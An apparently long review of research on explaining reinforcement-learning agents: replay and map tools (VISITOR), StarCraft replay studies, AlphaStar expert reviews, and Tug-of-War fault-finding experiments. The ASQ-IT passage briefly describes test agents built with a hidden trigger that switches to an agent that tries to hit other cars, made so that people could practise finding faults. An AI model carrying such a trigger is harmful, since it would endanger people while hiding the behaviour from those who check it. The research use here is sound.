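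The activation view puts two maps side by side, with observations on the left and the network's activations on the right. Selecting steps on one map draws lines to the same steps on the other. If two visibly different situations appear in the same place on the activation map, the network may not have learned to tell them apart. Metz and colleagues found this especially helpful for comparing stages of an agent's training.

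The transition view maps changes instead of states. It takes the difference between each pair of consecutive observations, adds the action and projects the result. Similar moves can then appear close together even if they happened in different parts of the game.

### Merging states to find where episodes diverge

The remaining version, the decision-point view, shows where episodes that had followed the same course split. These splits are hard to see in the state view because two trips down the same corridor rarely produce identical images, so their lines run side by side without meeting.

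The decision-point view merges states that are closer together than a chosen distance, then merges the lines that connect the same pairs of merged states. Bigger dots contain more states, and thicker lines represent more episodes. Suppose ten episodes go from state A to state B, after which six continue to C and four to D. The view draws one thick line from A to B and two thinner lines leaving B. Colour highlights B because the number of connections changes there.

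The merging distance affects what counts as a decision. If it is too small, the ten episodes stay separate and no fork appears, but if it is too large, the view can merge situations that differ in a small but important way. For example, two Ms. Pac-Man screens might be identical except for a ghost in the left-hand corridor. If the view merged them, an agent that turns right to avoid the ghost and left when the way is clear would seem to act inconsistently in the same situation.

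A fork can also be due to chance. An agent whose policy gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40% will split six to four on average, even in exactly the same situation. To find the cause, the user can open frames just before the split and compare their action probabilities. Metz and colleagues demonstrate a similar comparison with two agents. They select and label a decision point, then compare the agents' activations and action probabilities there.

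### What eight experts found in three games

The experts who expressed doubts about attribution maps in pre-study interviews had used them only for a few special cases. VISITOR includes such maps, but shows them for only one step at a time, next to the action probabilities.

Six experts took part in the first stage of the study. Metz and colleagues then revised the tool, after which two of the six experts returned and two new ones joined. Participants first explored VISITOR without a demonstration, then spent about 20 minutes on each task. The first task was to explain the successes and failures of a mediocre Breakout agent and suggest an improvement. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game with a limited oxygen supply, participants had to describe how an agent changed over five stages of training. In Ms. Pac-Man, they compared two agents trained with slightly different settings.

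| Game | Finding | Experts who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Important events, such as the ball breaking through the bricks | 8 of 8 |
| Breakout | Near misses caused by an imprecise action just before the ball arrived | 6 of 8 |
| Breakout | Always taking the most probable action would prevent some near misses | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | The untrained agent stood out, and later agents had learned to refill their oxygen | 4 of 5 |
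| Seaquest | The agent has to collect divers before it can refill | 2 of 5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | The reward stopped rising because the agents got stuck | 6 of 6 |

Two experts first noticed the oxygen refills on the map. Its vertical axis happened to match roughly the agent's position in the game and its horizontal axis the predicted value, so trips to the surface formed a distinctive shape. UMAP doesn't assign meanings to its axes, so this match holds only for that map. In Ms. Pac-Man, colouring the dots by action made it easy to see where the agents got stuck, and most experts recognized that they got stuck in the same places in different runs. One expert suggested that an agent had stopped in a corner because there was no immediate reward nearby.

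The suggested remedy for Breakout looks risky given the DQNViz experiment, where the agent without random actions stayed put for thousands of steps. The cases differ because the agent in VISITOR samples from its policy, while the DQN occasionally took a completely random action. Anyone adopting the remedy should still check whether the agent gets caught in a loop.

The study leader could suggest features during the tasks, so the counts partly reflect this help. No group did the same tasks with only videos and a reward chart, so the study can't show how many of the findings depended on VISITOR.

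### Why the experts navigated by reward

In the first stage, experts mostly navigated by the reward curve and largely neglected the map. The curve plots reward against time, like the charts they already used. Users can spot a sudden rise and move a slider to it to see the corresponding frame. In Breakout, this let experts quickly find the moment when the ball broke through the bricks.

The curve can show the reward at each step, the total so far, or the reward still to come in the episode. Users can compare the reward still to come with the agent's prediction to look for places where its value function is wrong. A gap in one episode doesn't prove an error, because the agent may have been lucky or unlucky.

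A dot's coordinates on the map have no units, and nearby dots may come from other episodes, so users have to open frames to learn what any region means. Experts found the map hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming. Even after a detailed explanation, most only partly understood how positions on the map related to situations in the game. Metz and colleagues had to encourage the experts to zoom, filter and change the colours.

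Users who navigate a replay by its reward curve can miss events that earn no immediate reward. A near miss in Breakout earns nothing, just like the many steps when the ball is in the air, so the reward at that step doesn't make it stand out. If collecting a diver in Seaquest doesn't bring an immediate reward, the curve wouldn't mark that either, which might explain why only two experts understood what the divers were for.

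In earlier versions, what the map displayed depended heavily on the zoom level, and experts sometimes couldn't make sense of it. In the redesign, Metz and colleagues added named options, such as "State Space" and "Decision Points", with sketches of what each would show. They also added more labels, an introduction to the map, the decision-point and activation views, and a list of agents with bar charts of their average reward and episode length.

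The four experts in the second stage gave the decision-point view an average of 5.5 out of 7, and one called it "my favorite". VISITOR's suitability for comparing agents scored 4.4 in the first stage and 6.0 with the two new experts in the second. The ratings are encouraging, but two people are too few to measure an improvement. The returning experts also said the tool had improved, though the changes were based partly on their own feedback. Neither the ratings nor the comments show whether the new views led to more accurate conclusions.

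### What a flat map distorts

Some distortion is unavoidable. A flat map can hold at most three points that are all the same distance apart. If four game states are equally different from one another, the best layout may be a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. A user would then see four close pairs and two distant ones, even though all six pairs are equally different. With thousands of states and thousands of pixels, the projection has to distort many distances in this way.

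t-SNE and UMAP give priority to keeping close neighbours together, at the expense of longer distances. t-SNE converts distances into similarities, using a curve that falls off quickly for the original data and one that falls off slowly for the map. As *Graying the Black Box* explains, this keeps the points from crowding together in the middle. It also exaggerates gaps. Leaving out the scaling that t-SNE applies, one can compare the two curves as $e^{-x^2}$ for a distance $x$ in the data and $1/(1+d^2)$ for a distance $d$ on the map:

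| Similarity | Distance in the data | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 9.95 |

From the first row to the last, the distance in the data grows 2.6 times, while the distance on the map grows ten times. UMAP uses a similar slowly falling curve for its map. A wide gap between two clusters is therefore poor evidence that they contain very different situations.

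The map can also represent pixel differences accurately and still mislead viewers about the game. Suppose the ball in Breakout covers 4 pixels and each brick covers 20. Moving the ball changes at most 8 pixels, whereas removing three bricks changes 60. A map based on raw pixels could therefore place a frame where the paddle is about to catch the ball next to one where it is about to miss. It could also place two equally good catches far apart because different bricks are missing.

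Empty areas are ambiguous too. Metz and colleagues note that the map can't show parts of the game that no agent has reached, because there are no data points for them. A blank space between two clusters might correspond to situations that the agents avoided, or to no situation that can occur in the game.

### Checking a cluster against its frames

VISITOR's proposed clusters need particular care because the algorithm groups steps by time as well as by position, so a cluster may be one continuous stretch of play. Colouring the dots by episode is a quick check. If nearly all of a cluster's dots come from one episode, the cluster may show only that consecutive frames look alike.

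If a Seaquest cluster seems to represent refilling oxygen, the analyst should open frames from its middle and edges, and from as many episodes as possible. A hundred consecutive frames of one trip to the surface are little more than one example. If the frames do show refilling, the next step is to look at frames outside the cluster. Finding no refills there would support the label, but finding many would mean that something else sets the cluster apart, such as the score, the stage of training or the enemies on screen.

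The analyst can test whether the cluster depends on the layout by rerunning the projection with a different random seed or neighbourhood size. If its members scatter, the analyst shouldn't treat them as a group without other evidence. If they stay together, they are probably similar in the data, but the analyst still has to look at the frames to see whether the similarity matters to the game.

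## StarCraft: how viewers search a replay and what they miss

The experts who used VISITOR had a reward curve to guide their search. A StarCraft replay has no such curve, and viewers have to decide both when and where on the map to look while the game continues elsewhere. Researchers at Oregon State University studied how people search these replays with the game's own viewer, which shows units, buildings and statistics but nothing from inside a neural network. The results therefore show how people search a long record, and they apply to tools with attribution maps only by analogy.

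In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight over territory. An additional base, known as an expansion, lets a player build a bigger army. Players see only what is near their own units, so they send scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. Professionals regularly perform several hundred actions per minute, far more than a viewer can follow.

### Searching as foraging

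Information foraging theory borrows its terms from models of predators and prey. The prey is the information a person wants. It lies in patches, which in a replay are places such as a corner of the map or a menu of buildings under construction. Cues, such as dots moving on a small overview map, hint at what a patch contains, and scent is what the viewer makes of a cue. According to the theory, people go where they expect the best return:

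$$\frac{\text{expected value of the information}}{\text{expected cost of reaching and understanding it}}$$

Viewers guess both quantities from experience and cues, and they are often wrong. But they can miss important events even when their guesses are right. Suppose a fight has a 60% chance of showing something important, a distant base has a 20% chance, and both are one click away. A viewer who always picks the more likely option will go to the fight every time and, over ten such choices, miss an average of two important events at the base.

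Earlier researchers had applied the theory to websites and programming, where the material mostly stays the same. A programmer tracing a bug chooses among a few paths, some very long. In StarCraft, most answers are only a few clicks away, but there are many places to click and their contents keep changing.

### Two professionals, one labelled as a computer

*Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017) studied how people forage in such a game. The researchers recruited 20 undergraduates with at least 10 hours of StarCraft experience. They excluded computer science students because they wanted people who knew the game but not machine learning. On average, the participants had played 93 hours casually and 47 hours competitively. They worked in pairs because people tend to talk when they work together.

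Every pair studied the same 16-minute game from a tournament match between two human professionals. The researchers had looked for a real AI that played well enough and found none, so they replaced the players' names with "Human" and "CPU1" and told participants that one player was an unfinished AI with some flaws. Participants were generally convinced, and one wondered whether the AI was trying to act like a human. The study can therefore show how people search when they believe they are assessing an AI, but not whether they would reach correct conclusions about one.

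The replay viewer let participants move around the map, see the game as either player saw it, and open tabs that list units or work in progress. They could also pause, rewind, fast-forward and change the speed. When they found an event they thought critical to the outcome, they wrote down its time, a note about it and the player involved. The researchers called these events key decision points. Afterwards, the researchers played back a recording of the session and asked participants why they had chosen those events. They also asked what participants had been looking for at a sample of pauses and clicks.

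To turn the sessions into counts, two researchers independently sorted about a fifth to a quarter of the interview answers and decision points into categories. Once they agreed 80% of the time, one of them sorted the rest. For the questions that participants asked aloud, the researchers relied on an earlier agreement check on different recordings, so they didn't measure how consistently they sorted these questions.

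### Mostly "what", rarely "why"

Participants asked 202 questions aloud, of which 148 were about what was happening or had happened. Only 21 were about why a player did or didn't do something, and about half of those followed a surprise. In earlier studies of other AI systems, by contrast, "why" was among the questions people asked most.

Two pairs asked 69% of all the questions, but without them "what" still accounts for 73% of the remaining 62 questions and "why" for 8%. A more serious problem is that participants were asking each other, and neither partner knew the AI's reasons, so they had little cause to ask about them. Some also expressed puzzlement in a remark instead of a question. The result is good evidence that viewers struggled to keep track of the game, but weaker evidence that they didn't want reasons.

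The participants' clicks also suggest that they struggled to keep up. Penney and colleagues classified 141 navigations that they had asked participants about in the interviews. In 46%, the participant was monitoring the game in general, and in another 21%, the participant was checking whether something they had already seen had changed. Only 26% were responses to a new event.

### Who paused, rewound and slowed down

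Pairs took between 21 and 61 minutes, with an average of 34, about twice the length of the game. The table shows how each pair used the time controls and how many of the game's eight expansions it marked as key decisions. Rewinds made only to look up the time of an event for the form are in brackets.

| Pair | Time taken | Rewinds (to look up a time) | How they used the controls | Expansions marked |
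|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:48 | 3 (1) | Watched one fight again | 7 |
| 2 | 20:40 | None | Long pause about a minute into the game | 7 |
| 3 | 55:08 | 12 (9) | Watched fights again, slowed one down | 8 |
| 4 | 32:16 | 2 | Watched the opening again, paused often to explain | 7 |
| 5 | 24:23 | 5 | Checked unit positions, reactions and scouting | 0 |
| 6 | 31:56 | 4 (2) | Watched two fights again | 6 |
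| 7 | 29:49 | None | Paused only to write | 3 |
| 8 | 21:27 | None | Paused only to write | 0 |
| 9 | 39:17 | 2 (1) | Watched one fight again, slowed down the whole game | 7 |
| 10 | 61:14 | "Lots" (some) | Rewound within rewinds, changed speed many times | 6 |

Penney and colleagues say Pairs 3 and 10 rewound most. But nine of Pair 3's 12 rewinds were to look up times, so the pair rewound to watch something again only three times, compared with five for Pair 5. The paper describes pauses as fairly common in all groups but doesn't count them. Four pairs paused for an average of 90 seconds during the first minute and a half of the game, when there was very little on the map. Later, when there might be 50 units of the same kind, participants gave them much less attention than they had given a single one.

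The seven pairs that rewound marked 5.9 expansions on average, compared with 3.3 for the three that didn't. This is poor evidence that rewinding helps people find things. Pair 2 never rewound and marked seven expansions, while Pair 5 rewound five times and marked none. The pairs also chose how to use the controls, so the more careful ones may have both rewound more and written down more. In some cases, pairs rewound because they had already decided to record an event.

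### Three costs and how viewers traded them

*What Should Be in an XAI Explanation?* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2018), a short paper on the same study, explains these choices as trade-offs among three costs.

Navigation cost is the clicks and time it takes to reach a piece of information. Pair 3 wanted to know whether one player was building anything new. The production tab would have answered this in two clicks, but the pair instead went from building to building on the map, which took seven navigations.

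Cognitive cost is the mental effort of choosing where to look, understanding what is there and remembering how it fits in. Rewinding raises it, because the viewer has to keep in mind both the earlier moment and the one they left. Pair 10, who rewound the most, complained that too much was happening at once to keep track of.

Information cost is what a viewer misses while looking elsewhere. Pair 7 never rewound, and one member was startled to discover that a player had been making an ultralisk den, a building that unlocks a powerful unit. To learn when and why the player started it, the pair would have had to rewind.

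Pairs 2, 7 and 8 mostly followed one line of events and skipped the others, which saved clicks and effort but meant they missed information. Pairs that rewound recovered some of this information, but doing so took more time and concentration. Nobody can say which strategy was better overall, because information, time and effort have no common unit. The researchers could count clicks and minutes, but they inferred mental effort from what participants said.

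Participants sometimes knew they were missing part of the game. When the researchers asked one member of Pair 10 about clicking elsewhere, the participant wished for several screens but had gone where the action seemed likely to be. A member of Pair 6 left a fight before it ended to see whether the player was replacing the lost army. This was sensible because the outcome was fairly clear, but the participant missed the end of the fight.

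### Missed expansions and forgotten scouts

Fighting and building together made up 85% of the 228 decision points. The researchers looked closely at expansions because eight of the ten pairs had marked at least three as key, and the replay's event log records when each one began. Only Pair 3 marked all eight expansions. If no pair marked the same base twice, these eight pairs marked 51 of a possible 64 and left out 13.

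Penney and colleagues attribute nine omissions to distracting cues. In eight of these, participants were watching units that were fighting or looked as if they might. During the last expansion, nearly 14 minutes into the game, Pair 7 was following some small fighting units that turned out to be doing nothing. Participants missed this expansion most often, which is understandable because there were hundreds of objects and events to follow. But a crowded screen can't fully explain the omissions, because some participants also missed the expansion at 1:30, when the game contained only 13 objects.

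These events were also far easier to see than the one-frame mistakes in CoinRun, because a new base takes a while to build and then stays on the map. Viewers can evidently miss even a slow event if they are looking elsewhere.

Participants paid less attention to scouting. They marked 23 scouting decisions, nearly all from before the fighting began, although both players kept scouting and participants had said that scouting mattered. Penney and colleagues conclude that fighting drew attention away from important but dull events.

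Participants may have seen events that they didn't record on the form. The researchers inferred that a pair had missed an expansion from what the pair was watching at the time and which expansions it marked before and after. This inference is reasonable for a pair that marked seven of eight expansions, but it doesn't work for Pair 5, which marked none. That pair included the most experienced participant, who had played about 1,000 hours of StarCraft II and described what he saw as a standard build. He may well have noticed every expansion and thought none of them worth recording. Participants could also have noticed some of the late scouting without recording it. Showing them the unmarked events afterwards and asking whether they had seen them would have helped to settle the question.

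### Commentators who can't pause

Professional commentators, known as shoutcasters, have to explain a game while it is being played. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2018) analysed ten tournament games with commentary by 16 shoutcasters, two per game. The shoutcasters had nearly the same replay tools as the students, but couldn't pause or rewind.

Most kept the production tab open by default, switched to a list of each side's units when opposing armies approached each other, and sometimes checked the losses after the fight. Signs of combat prompted 30 of their 51 visits to the unit list. They also switched 36 times to what a single player could see, in 29 cases to judge how well that player's scouting had worked. Only three of the ten student pairs kept the production tab open throughout, though Pair 3 could have used it instead of searching through the buildings.

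Commentators could still miss events with this routine. One pair had the camera on a fight at one player's base and completely missed a second fight at the other player's base. They found out only when one of them noticed that base was gone, and then they had to work out what had happened. Viewers who controlled the replay could have gone back to watch the fight.

Commentators also concentrated on events rather than reasons. Of their 1,024 explanations, 595 described what was happening, 27 gave a reason for an action and 6 gave a reason for not acting. A reason usually connects two moments in the game, and at live speed commentators have little time to recall the earlier one. Instead, they often described an event and then what might follow from it, so that a knowledgeable listener could guess the connection.

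*The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2021) compared the students with two commentators who had covered the same game. The commentators made 18 remarks about scouting, most of them after 5:20, by which time the students had largely stopped marking it. Since only the students could pause, this suggests that knowing where to look matters at least as much as having time to look. But the comparison is imperfect, because commentators talk continuously while the students wrote down only what they thought critical. Some students still talked about what the players could see late in the game.

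### When the player really was an AI

By then, DeepMind's AI player, AlphaStar, had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. MaNa won a further exhibition game after DeepMind made AlphaStar control its units in a more humanlike way. For the last part of the 2021 paper, Penney and colleagues analysed published videos in which experts tried to make sense of these games. The videos included live commentary on six games, a later review of seven games by Artosis (one of the live commentators), and MaNa's review of six. The reviewers could pause and rewind, and on average they took 1.25 times the length of a game, compared with 2.1 times for the 20 students.

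The experts could easily see what AlphaStar was doing but often couldn't tell whether it was a good idea. StarCraft players normally block the entrance to their base with a wall of buildings. AlphaStar usually didn't, which commentators considered a failing. When it did build a wall in one game, MaNa complained that he could see no tendencies in its play. It may have had none, because DeepMind used five differently configured networks under the name AlphaStar, and players were not necessarily facing the same one in every game.

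Their judgements also changed on review. In MaNa's fifth game, AlphaStar built a small support building inside his base. MaNa laughed at it, and Artosis called it about as worthless as anything could be. After about eight minutes of analysis, Artosis decided that the building had kept MaNa's units busy for long enough to justify building it. MaNa gave it no credit, blamed his own mistakes and recalled thinking during the game that AlphaStar must have a master plan. The two experts explained the game differently even though they had the same recording and the same controls.

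The longest investigation concerned workers, the units that gather resources. By convention, 16 workers are enough to mine the minerals at one base, and the game's display shows this number as the target. AlphaStar often had more than 20. During the live games, this surprised the commentators at first, but they became less dismissive as AlphaStar kept winning. Artosis pursued the question in his review by comparing the players' incomes at various points, and AlphaStar's was regularly higher.

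He then proposed two reasons for the extra workers. They might make it less damaging to lose a few in a raid, or they might be ready to move to the next base as soon as it opened. Anyone can check the income in the replay, but the reasons are guesses about an agent whose internal values he never saw. Artosis himself warned against rationalizing every odd move. One could test whether the extra workers help by limiting AlphaStar to 16 per base and counting its wins. Even a clear benefit would not show why AlphaStar builds them, since training could have produced the habit in a way that has little to do with either of his reasons.

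Several things besides the replay controls could explain why Artosis's second opinions were better informed. He had already seen some of the games live, he brought a written list of questions to the review, and he knew that AlphaStar had won ten games in a row. Any of these could have made him look harder for a good reason behind a strange move.

### What nobody has tested

None of the Oregon State studies assigned people to different navigation controls and compared what each group found. The students chose whether to rewind, and the commentators differed from the students in expertise, audience and task as well as in their controls. The studies show that people miss events and describe what they were looking at when they did, but any claim that pausing or rewinding would have helped, or that fewer controls would have hurt, is an inference.

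A limited search of later work found no experiment that varied pause, rewind or speed alone. The closest one involves a different kind of control, in a simulated highway setting. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system in which viewers choose conditions from menus, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4, and the system finds matching clips in a library of recorded play. The menus allow 30,000 queries. In foraging terms, a query replaces a long search with one quick step. A StarCraft viewer who could query for every new base would get all eight expansions at once, but would first have to think of asking for them.

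Amitai and colleagues compared this system with a fixed video summary in a fault-finding task, for people with some knowledge of AI. According to an earlier version of the paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), they built the faulty agents by joining two trained agents so that a trigger, such as being in lane 2 below another car, switched the driving from one to the other. In one case, the second agent tried to hit other cars. Viewers who could make queries did better at finding the faults, and the researchers saw them propose explanations and then reject some after watching more clips. But the two groups had different clips as well as different controls, and the choice of clips alone can make a large difference. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, a 2023 study of robot agents, about two-thirds of participants ranked three agents correctly when an algorithm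 had searched for contrasting clips, compared with under a third when they saw the first few clips instead.

Penney and colleagues propose two other aids, a recommender that suggests where to look next and a to-do list for questions that a sudden battle interrupts, but they tested neither in StarCraft. Researchers later took another approach with a game called Tug-of-War, using fixed questions to guide viewers through a replay.

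The StarCraft replay would suit a direct test of the playback controls, because viewers' answers could be checked against its event log. Researchers could randomly assign viewers to watch at live speed, to pause only, or to pause and rewind freely. Everyone would need the same total time, so the live-speed group should probably watch the game twice. Otherwise, any advantage of rewinding might come from spending longer on the game. Afterward, viewers would go through a list of events and say which they had seen and how much each had mattered. Their answers would distinguish the scouts they overlooked from those they saw but thought unimportant.

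## Tug-of-War: guiding review with fixed questions

The StarCraft viewers chose where to look and what to ask, and they asked mostly about what was happening. Researchers at Oregon State University later gave viewers more direction. They built a simpler game, trained an agent whose reasoning viewers could partly read, and had viewers answer a fixed set of questions at each decision.

### A small game and a two-step look-ahead

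Tug-of-War, the game described in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), runs on the StarCraft II engine. Two AI players fight along a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, at a "decision point", both players choose what to buy. They can buy buildings in only one lane at a time, and each building produces one soldier per round. The soldiers march and fight without further orders. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 decision points, the player with the weakest base loses.

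A marine building costs 50 minerals, a baneling building 75 and an immortal building 200. Players can also buy pylons, which raise their income. Leaving pylons aside, a player with 200 minerals has 21 options, including buying nothing. With more money, the number can reach tens of thousands.

The agent narrows these down with three learned functions:

- The action-ranking function gives each possible purchase a quick score, and the agent drops the low-scoring ones.
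- The transition function predicts the state of the game one round later from the current state and both players' purchases.
- The leaf-evaluation function estimates the chance of winning from the last state the agent looks at.

One network does both the ranking and the evaluation, so an error in it can affect which purchases the agent considers as well as how it rates them.

In the version Lam and colleagues studied, the agent pairs 20 of its own purchases with 10 enemy purchases, which gives 200 predicted states after one round. From each of these states, it pairs five of its own purchases with three of the enemy's, which adds 3,000 states after two rounds. It then picks the purchase with the best worst case. Suppose marines in the top lane would give a 90% chance of winning if the enemy reinforced the top and 40% if it reinforced the bottom, while marines in the bottom lane would give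 70% and 65%. The agent would buy for the bottom lane, where the worst case is 65%. This rule is cautious because the players choose at the same time, so the enemy can't see the purchase before responding.

The researchers used the record of this search, called a look-ahead tree, as the agent's explanation. Its predictions are about bases and soldiers, so a viewer can check them against the game's rules. For example, a base can't regain health, so a tree in which one does must contain an error. Errors in an attribution map are harder to find this way because the rules don't determine which pixels should matter.

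In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested what the predicted states add by having 22 students review the same agent. Half saw only the possible purchases and their estimated values, while the other half could also open the predicted states. Students who could open them made 48 remarks that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. The students without the predicted states reported four faults, all of them objections to the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend its money. The other group reported nine faults, some of which were specific predictions that were wrong.

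But the tree doesn't explain the networks that produced it. For example, one student asked where the percentages came from, which the tree doesn't show.

### Predict, watch, describe, then open the explanation

After-Action Review is a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. A leader asks soldiers what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen, why, and how to do better. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted it into After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. A facilitator first explains the game and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the viewer then goes through a loop:

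1. Write down what should happen next.
2. Watch the agent's decision and describe what happened.
3. Suggest why it happened, then open the agent's explanation.
4. Say what the agent should have done differently.

After the last decision, the viewer sums up what they have learned about the agent.

The order matters because people can find a reason for almost any move once they have seen it, as the AlphaStar reviewers did. The same viewer might explain marines bought for the top lane as pressing an advantage and marines bought for the bottom lane as protecting a weak base. If the viewer wrote "bottom lane" beforehand and the agent then buys for the top lane, the written error is harder to explain away. Writing down a reason before opening the tree works in a similar way, since the viewer can compare it with what the agent calculated.

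In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues say they asked for predictions so that users would second-guess the agent instead of passively going along with it, but that they never tested this element by itself. In an experiment with an earlier game, their participants predicted 14 decisions, and there was no evidence that their predictions improved.

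Predicting first also didn't prevent invented explanations. In the first study in *After-Action Review for AI*, 11 students reviewed decisions this way, and several still became sure of the agent's long-term plan. One felt certain that it was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base. The agent might have had a habit that looked like such a plan, but its search tree extended only two rounds ahead, so the tree couldn't have shown a long-term plan.

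### Three levels of review

The first AAR/AI prototypes had a replay and a tree, and the researchers chose which decisions people would review. Someone investigating a real loss has to choose from up to 40 decisions. In *Why did my AI agent lose?* (2021), Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues redesigned the tool to help with that choice and gave each of its three levels its own questions.

| Level | What the viewer sees | What the forms ask |
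|---|---|---|
| Episode | Charts of base health, of the forces in each lane, and of the estimated chance of winning for each possible purchase | Which decisions deserve a closer look |
| Decision | The replay, and a summary that compares the agent's prediction with what happened | What the agent will do, what it did, and why |
| Explanation | The look-ahead tree for that decision | What is wrong with the agent's reasoning, why, and what to change |

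A full tree would be overwhelming, so the tool collapses most of it. Time runs from left to right, and each row shows one possible purchase and its estimated chance of winning. At first, only the top row shows the predicted future of its purchase, and the viewer has to expand the other rows to see theirs. The tool leaves out the internal details of the networks because Tabatabai and colleagues thought people without AI training were unlikely to want them.

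Collapsing the tree makes it readable, but many viewers may never expand it. Dodge and colleagues had screen recordings for 21 of the 22 students who used an earlier interactive tree. Ten of those 21 only panned and zoomed, so they saw only the branches displayed at the start. The collapsed rows therefore need enough information for viewers to notice an unusual one.

### Jane's lost game

Tabatabai and colleagues demonstrate the tool with a usage scenario rather than a user study. They invented the user, "Jane", who knows StarCraft II but not AI, but the game and its faults come from their trained agent. The scenario shows how the levels are meant to work together, but they already knew where the faults were when they wrote it.

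Jane wants to know why the agent lost. The health chart shows that its bottom base suddenly began losing health at decision 13. The chart of forces shows that the two sides were fairly balanced in the top lane, but the enemy had been building an advantage in the bottom lane since about decision 11. She notes that the agent may have missed this threat.

The summary for decision 11 shows that the enemy bought nine marines for the bottom lane, when the agent had predicted a single immortal. Jane predicts that the agent will respond in the bottom lane, but in the replay it buys for the top lane. She writes that this left the bottom lane vulnerable, and guesses that the agent was trying to win in the top lane before it lost in the bottom.

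She then opens the tree for decision 12. Most of the purchases have an estimated 98–99% chance of winning, including many in the bottom lane. She concludes that the agent was aware of the threat but underestimated how urgent it was, and recommends more training on similar situations. The percentages suggest that the agent rated the options almost equally, so a very small error could have decided which lane it chose. They don't support her guess about a race between the lanes.

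Next, Jane looks for other faults. The chart of estimated chances shows nearly every purchase as a likely win for most of the game, but the estimates begin to swing wildly at decision 13. She goes straight to the tree for that decision. It has fewer rows, probably because the agent had little money left. The top purchase has a 98.7% chance of winning, and the next has 0.5%. When she expands the second row, she sees that the two purchases differ by only one marine unit, the weakest in the game.

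Jane blames the transition function for being too sensitive to marines, but the leaf-evaluation function could equally be at fault. To tell which, she would have to compare the predicted states in the two rows. If they are nearly identical, the transition function has treated the purchases alike, so the error must come from the evaluation. Khanna and colleagues used a very similar pair of purchases in the experiment below and classed that fault as an evaluation error.

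It is also possible, though unlikely, that one marine would have decided the game by saving a base that was about to fall. Playing on from decision 13 many times with each purchase would settle this. Jane can record a cause on the form without ruling out the alternatives.

### The controlled experiment

The best evidence for the fixed questions comes from Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They recruited 65 people with at least 10 hours' experience of real-time strategy games and no classes in AI or machine learning. A coin flip assigned 33 to AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group. Everyone attended by video call, had a 30- to 40-minute tutorial, and knew that the agent would lose. They then looked for problems in its reasoning at decisions 8 and 15, for 10 to 40 minutes each.

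Both groups had the same replay and the same trees, and both predicted the agent's purchase before watching it. The experiment therefore tested what came after the prediction:

- After watching, the comparison group described what the agent had done. The AAR/AI group also said why they thought it had done this and what they would change.
- The AAR/AI group answered similar questions about every problem they reported in the tree, and could give each one a label.
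- The AAR/AI group had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the comparison group could move around freely.

The trees contained ten known faults, five in each decision. Participants could earn one point for locating each fault and another for describing it, for a maximum of 20. Recall is the share of the 20 points a participant earned. Precision is the points earned divided by twice the number of problems reported, so it falls if someone reports many problems that aren't among the ten faults.

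| Average per participant | AAR/AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all faults | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Recall, evaluation faults | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Recall, transition faults | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Precision, all faults | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The difference in recall is large, with a Cohen's d of 1.12, meaning the averages are 1.12 standard deviations apart. The difference in precision is medium (d = 0.51) and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The AAR/AI group reported twice as many problems, but its higher precision suggests that it didn't score higher simply by flagging everything, which should have lowered precision.

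Khanna and colleagues also state that AAR/AI participants were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. This overstates the result, because their figure of 5.9 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 10% of the comparison group found a fault, odds 5.9 times as high would mean about 40% of the AAR/AI group found it, or four times the share. On the points scale, the AAR/AI group did 2.9 times as well.

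Both groups missed most of the faults. Even with the questions, the average participant earned fewer than five of the 20 points. The low precision is less worrying because the facilitator told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, while the scoring gave credit for only ten problems.

The experiment can't show which part of AAR/AI helped. The rule about finishing each row could have produced much of the benefit by making people search the tree systematically. The AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer on both decisions, though they didn't report feeling more rushed. Labels that named a concept, such as "troop_calculation", were associated with higher scores, but people who understood a fault would also have found it easier to name. A third group with the row rule and the same amount of time, but no extra questions, would help separate these explanations.

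### What guidance costs, and what chosen decisions hide

Before that experiment, Lam and colleagues had tried free exploration with three of the system's main software developers and two designers of the agent. Over about four hours, these five looked for faults in 13 lost games. They soon gave up on early decisions, where most purchases had similar chances of winning. They had more success with decisions just before sudden drops in the estimated chance of winning, and with those where the estimates varied sharply between purchases. One tree predicted that a nearly destroyed base would recover. Another showed immortals for a player who had no building to produce them.

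These experts didn't need a form to tell them what to check, because they knew that the transition and evaluation functions could fail separately and had ideas about where failures were likely. Fixed questions probably help most when reviewers lack that knowledge and have to work out a method as well as an answer. Several of the 11 students in the first study said that the questions kept their thinking organized. One, who had enough gaming experience to feel sure of the agent's behaviour already, said that they didn't help.

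Answering the questions takes a lot of time. In that study, each loop took up to five to seven minutes, and the students reviewed only every third decision of a 22-decision game. At this pace, reviewing all 40 decisions of a full game would take between 3 hours 20 minutes and 4 hours 40 minutes. Some students found the questions repetitive, and Dodge and colleagues suggest letting people choose where to pause.

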